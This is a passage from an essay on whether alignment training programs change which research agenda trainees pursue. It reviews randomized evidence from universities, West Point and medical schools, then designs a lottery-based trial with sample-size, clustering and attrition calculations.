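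Other trainees stayed close to where they started. Joseph Bloom trained with Nanda and now leads the UK AI Security Institute's work on model transparency. When Cody Rushing gave MATS his account, he was still working on AI control with Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research. Johannes Treutlein wrote a paper with Hubinger, started a PhD and later joined Anthropic to stress-test alignment methods. MATS chose these stories for a page that recruits applicants, so counting the stayers and leavers on it would not give a reliable estimate of how many trainees change research areas.

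Employers can also change which agenda people work on. In 2024 Kidd wrote that he would have been excited for five MATS alumni to continue their work on empirical agent foundations at MIRI. But MIRI had shifted toward technical governance, and one of the five, Peter Barnett, was exploring that with Lisa Thiergart. A follow-up survey would count Barnett as having changed agendas, but his case isn't evidence that meeting governance researchers during training changes people's minds.

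### When someone else picks the subject

Trainees choose their streams, so their later agendas can't show how much the streams influenced them. Universities offer better evidence because they sometimes decide which subjects students meet, for reasons unrelated to the students' interests.

At the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, first-year students had to write a long paper in business, economics or law before choosing a major. Too many wanted business, so a computer program assigned some of them to another subject, effectively at random. Fricke and colleagues studied 3,229 students who had ranked business first, economics second and law third. Of these, 533 wrote in economics and 235 in law.

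The economics paper raised the share of students choosing an economics major by 2.7 percentage points in a group where 5.9% chose one, or about 14 extra economics majors among the 533. A simple comparison of everyone at the university, including students who had asked for economics, would have put the effect at 13.5 points, five times as high. Finding that most interpretability trainees were still in interpretability three years later would probably exaggerate the effect of training in a similar way, because most of the continuity could come from what they wanted before they arrived.

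The effect also seems to have faded. Among students enrolled long enough to graduate, the intervention in the economics paper raised the share choosing economics by 3.2 percentage points at first and by 1.6 points at graduation. The graduation estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or an effect as large as the first.

Fricke and colleagues also separated students who wrote about typical economics topics, such as monetary policy, from those who wrote about less expected ones, such as environmental regulation. Only the less expected topics attracted students to economics, raising the share who chose it by at least 3.6 percentage points. Typical topics appeared to put students off, although they made up just 15% of the economics papers under the narrower definition. The researchers attribute the pattern to students discovering that the field was broader than they had thought.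 If this holds for alignment, someone introducing agent foundations should avoid the exercise that newcomers already associate with it.

### The course in front of them

At the US Military Academy at West Point, second-year cadets take economics, philosophy, American politics and geography. The registrar randomly decides which two a cadet takes in autumn and which two in spring. Cadets have a few weeks in the autumn to choose a major. Patterson, Pope and Feudo (2023), in *Timing Matters*, used records on 8,777 cadets to test whether the order of the courses affected which major they chose.

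Taking a course in autumn rather than spring more than doubled the chance that a cadet initially chose its subject as a major, from 2.6% to about 5.4%. The increase was around 5 points for economics and geography, 1.6 for American politics and 0.6 for philosophy. By graduation, when everyone had taken all four courses, the average difference had fallen from about 2.8 points to about 1.4. Some cadets had dropped the subject they first chose, and others had added one they took in spring.

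| What the university assigned | Students | Effect on first choice of major | Effect at graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics paper instead of business (Fricke and colleagues) | 3,229 | +2.7 points (average 5.9%) | +1.6 points, possibly zero |
| Law paper instead of business (Fricke and colleagues) | The same 3,229 | +1.6 points (average 0.7%) | +1.3 points, possibly zero |
| Course during the semester of choice instead of the next one (Patterson and colleagues) | 8,777 | +2.8 points (2.6% otherwise) | +1.4 points (3.5% otherwise) |

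The graduation figures for St. Gallen leave out students who entered after 2010.

Patterson and colleagues doubt that the cadets were mainly learning which subject suited them. Taking a course in autumn made cadets more likely to major in that subject, even when they did badly in the course or gave it poor reviews. The effect was no smaller for those who were interested in the subject before they arrived. The researchers think cadets favored whichever subject came to mind most easily, and many then stayed with it, although changing majors took only two signatures and their specialized courses hadn't begun.

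This complicates the case for exposure. A program that sends more people into agent foundations may have helped them judge it, or may just have put it in front of them in the week they had to choose. Counting the agendas trainees later work on doesn't show which happened. Trainees apply for the extension, and often for their first jobs, after weeks of thinking about one mentor's project. If they choose as the cadets did, they will tend to favor that project over anything they tried in week 1.

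Being tired when they encounter a subject can also affect whether people pursue it. Haggag, Patterson and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution Bias in Major Decisions*, found that West Point cadets whose section of a course met at 7:30 a.m. were roughly 10% less likely to major in that subject. The effect was similar for cadets who came to a later class straight from other classes. The cadets seem to have blamed the subject for their tiredness. A trainee who hears about a new agenda at the end of a ten-hour day may do the same.

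West Point has also randomly assigned officers to cadets as mentors. Female cadets were 4.6 percentage points more likely to make their mentor's branch of the Army their first choice if the mentor was a woman rather than a man. So a cadet's choice of field can depend on who their mentor is.

### Clinical rotations

Medical students rotate through hospital departments before choosing a specialty, and an alignment program might similarly rotate trainees through research agendas. *The power of rotation schedules on the career selection decisions* (Bechara, Shah and Lindor, 2023) examined 115 students at Mayo Medical School in Minnesota who had no control over their third-year schedules. Each week's delay before a student first encountered a specialty lowered the odds of choosing it by about 2%, and each additional week spent in it raised the odds by 69%.

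The 69% probably exaggerates the effect of exposure. Students could pick one or two electives in their fourth year, and someone who had already decided on urology would naturally choose more of it. The three students who went into radiation oncology had spent an average of eight weeks in it, while the others had spent almost none. It looks much more like these three had already chosen the field than like their schedule influenced them.

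The timing result has a related problem, because Bechara and colleagues treated a specialty that a student never saw as if it had come in week 101, after the schedule ended. Their timing measure therefore partly compares seeing a specialty with never seeing it. In 10 of 17 specialties, students who chose the specialty had met it significantly earlier than other students, but most other students never saw eight of those ten. Timing made no significant difference in internal medicine, surgery, psychiatry and four other specialties that most students saw. The paper lists pediatrics as an exception, but the gap was only about three weeks, and timing varied so much between students that chance could easily explain it.

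With so few students in each specialty, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But a larger group showed no effect of timing either. Of 204 students from five medical schools who went into obstetrics and gynecology between 2019 and 2023, no more than expected had rotated through it early in the year. The evidence from medicine therefore gives little reason to schedule a neglected agenda first, and the results from West Point favor scheduling it close to the decision.

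### Would trainees respond in the same way?

The students at St. Gallen had asked to write about something else, so they most resemble trainees who end up in a stream they hadn't ranked highly, or who spend two days of a pitch week on an agenda they would never have picked. The study is much less informative about trainees in their first-choice stream, whose mentors may only be strengthening an interest they already had.

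Trainees are also older and have more to lose by changing fields. The St. Gallen students were about 20, and the cadets had not yet taken any specialized courses. In the 2024 MATS survey, 60% of respondents had at least a master's degree. A trainee with a doctorate in machine learning can't move into mathematical philosophy just by getting two signatures. But someone three months into alignment may have no firm view about its agendas, whatever her degree, and could be as easy to sway as a first-year student.

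The distance between fields probably matters more than age. Fricke and colleagues thought that moving from business to economics might not be a big change, and that an economics paper would probably have less effect on someone planning to study English. For an interpretability trainee, AI control may be about as close as economics is to business, while agent foundations could be more distant, as economics is from English. The same kind of encounter might therefore move people between the large empirical agendas but bring few to the small ones.

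Exposure in these studies lasted longer than anything most programs offer outside a trainee's own stream, such as a two-day trial or an evening seminar. The St. Gallen students had about four months for their papers, alongside other courses, and the cadets took each course for a semester. A trainee's main project is much more intensive than either, with ten or twelve weeks of full-time work, so if exposure has any effect, it should favor the first mentor's agenda most.

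Students can usually change their major if they want to, but a trainee who comes to prefer agent foundations still needs an employer or a grant, and there may be no opening. She might take a job in evaluations and read about agent foundations at weekends. If a program asked her only where she worked, it would conclude that exposing her to other agendas had failed. To detect the change in her preference, it would also have to ask which agenda she would choose if funding were equal.

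If a program introduced each of its 120 trainees to an agenda they hadn't chosen, and this worked as well as the intervention in the economics paper, about three more trainees would choose that agenda at first, and one or two might still be working on it later. One or two more people would make little difference to interpretability, but they would matter more to agent foundations, which had only about five trainees in the whole winter 2023-24 round.

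## How a program could test an intervention

The university studies could isolate the effect of exposure because a computer or a registrar decided which subject each student encountered. A training program could assign co-mentors, seminar invitations or even some of its places in the same way, but it would first have to decide exactly what to measure.

### The difference to measure

Call a trainee a switcher if her later agenda differs from her first mentor's. The effect of an intervention is then:

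effect = S₁ − S₀

Here S₁ is the share of trainees who would become switchers if the program offered them the intervention, and S₀ is the share if it did not. No trainee can go through the program both with and without the offer, so the program has to estimate the shares from two groups that should differ only in whether it offered them the intervention.

A program would need to decide how to classify some cases before it sees any results. Someone who leaves alignment for an ordinary software job has no later agenda, so leavers need their own category. Counting them as switchers could make an intervention look successful because it drove people out of the field. The list of agendas also affects who counts as a switcher. A trainee who moves from interpretability to AI control has switched if the list has separate entries for the two, but not if it groups them under empirical work.

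The effect is also a net figure. Suppose a second mentor persuades ten trainees in a hundred to leave their first agenda, and persuades ten others, who would have left, to stay. The measured effect would be zero, even though the mentor changed twenty trainees' decisions.

### Why alumni records are not enough

Comparing alumni who went to many seminars with alumni who skipped them would be much easier but could be misleading, because optional events attract people who are already curious. Seminar-goers would probably switch more often even if the seminars did nothing.

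Choosing a mentor causes the same problem. According to *Role Models' Influence on Specialty Choice for Residency Training*, students who met a generalist physician they admired during medical school had 2.6 times the odds of training as generalists four years after graduation. But students who already leaned toward general practice may have sought out generalists to admire.

Random assignment within a round solves this, because both groups face the same job vacancies and the same popular agendas. Comparing one round with the next would mix the intervention's effect with changes in programs, jobs and the popularity of agendas.

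### Staying can be a success

A higher rate of switching isn't necessarily better. *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* found that business students without an entrepreneurial background were less likely to start companies later if more of their classmates had been entrepreneurs. The whole decline was in ventures that failed, probably because experienced classmates helped these students see which plans were bad. Anyone who counted only new companies would have concluded that the experienced classmates were a bad influence.

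A trainee might spend two weeks with an agent foundations mentor, find the case for it weak, and return to interpretability with better reasons for working on it. To detect this, a program could ask all trainees to write the best argument against their own agenda and the best case for one other. Researchers from those agendas could grade the answers without knowing which trainees had received the intervention. The program could then distinguish people who stayed after considering an alternative from people who never considered one.

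### Drawing lots for matches and co-mentors

When a program combines mentors' rankings with applicants' rankings, some near ties are likely. Suppose an interpretability mentor and a control mentor both rank the same two applicants next to each other, and both applicants would be about equally happy in either stream. The program could toss a coin to decide which applicant joins which stream. Two years later, it could compare how many of the people assigned to each stream this way work on interpretability.

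This would test the worry behind all the interventions, that newcomers keep their first mentor's agenda. There may be a fair number of near ties, since MATS found that some summer 2026 applicants appeared in the rankings of streams they had not flagged when they first applied (although flagging was optional for most tracks). But many ties will be between two streams on the same agenda, and the test can't use those. The result would also apply only to people with weak preferences, who may be easier to sway than others.

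Assigning co-mentors by lottery tests an intervention more directly. If 60 trainees want a second mentor from another agenda and only 30 can have one, drawing lots is a fair way to decide, and the other 30 become the comparison group. The weakness is that a few people would do all the co-mentoring. If one of them is unusually persuasive, the program will have measured that person's effect rather than the effect of co-mentoring in general.

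Randomly assigned mentors have changed careers outside AI alignment. Eesley and Wang (2017), in *Social influence in career choice*, studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly gave students a mentor who was or was not an entrepreneur. Students whose mentor was an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents had not been entrepreneurs. A summary by the Innovation Growth Lab adds that the effect was stronger for students with two mentors. It also reports that students mentored by an entrepreneur more often joined young companies but were no more likely to found one, so a trial that counted only founders would have missed the effect.

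*A Comparison of Internal Dispositions and Career Trajectories* describes the closest precedent in research training, a ten-week summer program in neuroscience. Over four summers, the organizers randomly assigned 155 undergraduates to two groups, and nobody could ask to switch. One group of 79 worked as apprentices in working laboratories, with more than 30 to choose from. The other 76 shared one teaching laboratory, where a changing team of about eight instructors taught them to study crayfish. They then designed their own experiments in small groups.

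Four to seven years later, the organizers knew the careers of 116 participants. About 47% were in research, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The organizers concluded that the shared laboratory worked at least as well as apprenticeship, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion. With about 58 known careers in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 25 percentage points in the share working in research, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. It also recorded whether people stayed in science, but not which topics they chose. The trial does show that a selective summer program can assign mentoring at random and find out what most participants are doing years later.

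### Random invitations to seminars

A program could run a cheaper test by inviting a random half of its trainees to seminars on other agendas. To avoid giving some trainees less than others, it could instead invite everyone to the same number of seminars but randomly choose which agendas each person hears about. It could later check whether trainees work on an agenda more often if they were invited to hear about it.

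However, an invitation doesn't guarantee attendance. Suppose 60% of invited trainees attend and 10% of the others also come. The invitation changes attendance for only half the group, so if attending raises switching by 15 percentage points, the switching rate will be only 7.5 points higher in the invited group. The program should still compare everyone it invited with everyone it didn't, because comparing attendees with non-attendees would bring back the problem of curious people. It can then divide the 7.5 points by 0.5, the difference in attendance rates, to recover the 15 points, assuming that an invitation doesn't affect switching among people whose attendance it doesn't change.

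### Mentors just above and below the cut-off

A program that accepts mentors above a certain rating could, without a lottery, compare the trainees of mentors just above and just below the cutoff. Those mentors should be about equally good, so the cutoff works somewhat like random assignment. But rejected mentors have no trainees to compare. MATS did accept some mentors rated below 7, but partly to add neglected agendas, so their trainees would differ from the others in the respect being studied.

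There are also too few mentors near the line. If ten of them had two trainees each, the comparison would rest on 20 people. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) set a bare minimum of eight groups for a trial that randomizes groups, and advise special corrections when there are fewer than about 40. Ten mentors who weren't randomized would provide much weaker evidence.

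### How many trainees a trial needs

Suppose 30% of trainees switch without the intervention and 45% switch with it. Both figures are guesses, since no program has published its rate. The program wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the intervention does nothing (the significance level). Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

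n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, here 0.375. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The top of the fraction is (1.342 + 0.570)², or about 3.65, and the bottom is 0.15², or 0.0225. Dividing gives 162.4, so each group needs 163 people, for a total of 326. A slightly simpler formula in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, gives 160 per group.

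That is enough if the program draws lots for individual trainees. Some interventions, such as a co-mentor for a whole stream, require it to draw lots for streams. Trainees in a stream share a mentor and often hear about the same jobs, so three of them tell the program less than three unrelated people would. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the usual correction:

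multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trainees per stream. The correlation ρ is 0 if trainees in the same stream are no more alike than trainees in different streams, and 1 if all trainees in a stream make the same choice. With streams of three and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.4 and the total rises to about 456 trainees in 152 streams, which would take four rounds of 120 trainees.

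The 0.2 is also a guess. Naqvi and colleagues give a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching interventions, but trainees who share a mentor are probably more alike in their later agendas than they would be in, say, exam scores. Streams also vary in size. If they average three trainees with a standard deviation of 1.5, Rutterford and colleagues' correction for unequal groups raises the multiplier to 1.55 and the total to 505, so the trial would need a fifth round.

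The assumed effect matters far more than any of this, and a rise of 15 points is large. The papers and courses in the university studies had effects of about three points, though those studies measured moves into one particular subject. To detect a rise from 30% to 33%, a program would need more than 7,500 trainees, even if it randomly assigned them as individuals. At three rounds of 120 a year, that would take about 21 years. A single round of 120 could reliably detect only a rise from 30% to 55% or more.

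Several programs could run the same trial and pool their results, which Hickey and colleagues suggest as one remedy for studies that cannot find enough participants. The programs would have to agree on a list of agendas and what counts as the intervention. Even a small trial would be useful to other programs if its organizers published the result regardless of the outcome.

### When fewer than half reply

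Some trainees in a trial will also not answer surveys sent after the program. In MATS's 2024 survey, 46% of alumni responded. The table uses Rutterford and colleagues' correction for missing answers, and assumes that trainees in the same stream decide independently whether to reply.

| Who the program draws lots for | Everyone's later agenda known | 75% known | 46% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual trainees | 326 trainees (3 rounds) | 435 (4 rounds) | 709 (6 rounds) |
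| Whole streams of three | 456 trainees (4 rounds) | 565 (5 rounds) | 839 (7 rounds) |

If whole streams reply or stay silent together, the 839 rises to about 992. A program that ran only the original four rounds and heard from 46% of trainees would have a 56% chance of detecting the effect.

Adding trainees doesn't help if the people who reply to the survey differ from those who don't. Suppose the intervention has no effect, and 40 out of every 100 trainees switch in both groups. In the comparison group, switchers have lost touch with the program, so 14 of the 40 reply, along with 32 of the 60 who stayed, and the survey shows about 30% switching. In the intervention group, co-mentors have kept in touch with the switchers, so 21 of the 40 reply, along with 32 of the 60 who stayed, and the survey shows about 40%. The program would report a ten-point effect that doesn't exist, and a larger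 trial would make it more confident in that result.

It would be better for a trial to look up where everyone in both groups works than to depend on survey replies, though a short survey could fill the gaps. When MATS published the 2024 survey, it said that where alumni work is usually public information and that it was researching this separately for each person.

### Sorting later work into agendas

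A person's papers are a better guide to their agenda than their employer's name. Two people could independently assign each paper to an agenda from a list fixed in advance, with a third settling disagreements. None of them should know which group the person was in. Removing names and acknowledgments would also help, because a coder who sees a famous interpretability researcher among the coauthors may label the paper as interpretability. Some papers will fit two agendas, such as one on detecting planned sabotage from a model's internals, so the program needs a rule for counting them.

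If coders wrongly recorded one switcher in ten as a stayer and one stayer in ten as a switcher, the apparent rates would be 34% and 46% instead of 30% and 45%. To detect this smaller difference, the trial would need 261 people per group instead of 163.

Some trainees are still finishing work from the program a year later, so a program could measure outcomes at 12 months and again at 24, and treat the second as the main result. Early effects can also fade. In *A randomized controlled trial of mentoring interventions for underrepresented minorities* (2016), training for mentors seemed to make scholars more satisfied with them in the short term, but the effect did not last. *One year outcomes of a mentoring scheme for female academics* recommends waiting as long as 5 to 10 years to see career progress. But people can change topics sooner than they win promotion, and some of the agendas on the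 list may not exist in ten years, so two years seems a reasonable compromise.

Before it tells trainees their match, the program should also ask them which agenda they intend to pursue, so that it doesn't mistake an interest they arrived with for a change of mind. Their answers would make the estimate more precise, because part of the variation in later agendas reflects what people wanted from the start.

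### Trainees who live together

A trainee who is given a co-mentor who works on AI control may explain that agenda to a housemate who has no such co-mentor. If the housemate also switches to control, the two groups become more alike and the effect of the co-mentor looks smaller. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in trials of complex mental health treatments, about one in eight people in the comparison group typically received the treatment anyway.

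With that much spillover, the difference in the example would shrink from 15 points to about 13, and a trial that randomized individuals would need 430 people instead of 326. Randomizing streams would take 456, so randomizing individuals remains slightly better until spillover reaches about 15%. Hemming and Taljaard likewise advise randomizing the smallest units possible, because preventing spillover often requires more participants than tolerating it. Randomizing whole houses would take 619 people, assuming ten per house and a correlation of only 0.1 within houses.

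Keeping the groups apart is also hard. *Randomized Controlled Study to Test the Effectiveness of Developmental Network Coaching* (Mubasher, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which early-career researchers got coaching in grant writing, and some also got help building a network of mentors. To limit spillover, the team randomized institutions and had each coach work with only one group. But participants joined in batches, and institutions and coaches that already had people in one group had to stay in it, which made it harder to keep the groups balanced. A mentor who returned to an alignment program for another round would have to stay in the same group too. Of the trial's first 60 participants, 23 withdrew, ten of them when the pandemic began.

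Spillover may be part of the benefit of seminars and shared housing. If one trainee hears a good talk and convinces three housemates, a comparison of individuals would leave out most of the talk's effect. To measure the total effect, a program would have to randomize by house and run a larger trial.

### Would a lottery spoil good matches?

Mentors may object to a lottery because they spend weeks choosing trainees. Their objection is strong when one applicant is clearly the best fit, and no program should randomize that choice. It is weaker when the choice is between applicants a mentor ranked eleventh and twelfth, since what MATS knew from applications explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings. The program should also tell applicants about the lottery in advance and let them opt out.

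Excluding everyone with a clear preference makes the trial slower. If one trainee in five had a near tie between agendas, each round of 120 would contribute 24 people, and reaching 326 would take 14 rounds. Mentors in small agendas might never take part, because an agent foundations mentor who finds only one suitable applicant has no tie to break. A co-mentor lottery could include that mentor, who would keep the applicant and also spend an hour a week with a trainee from another stream.
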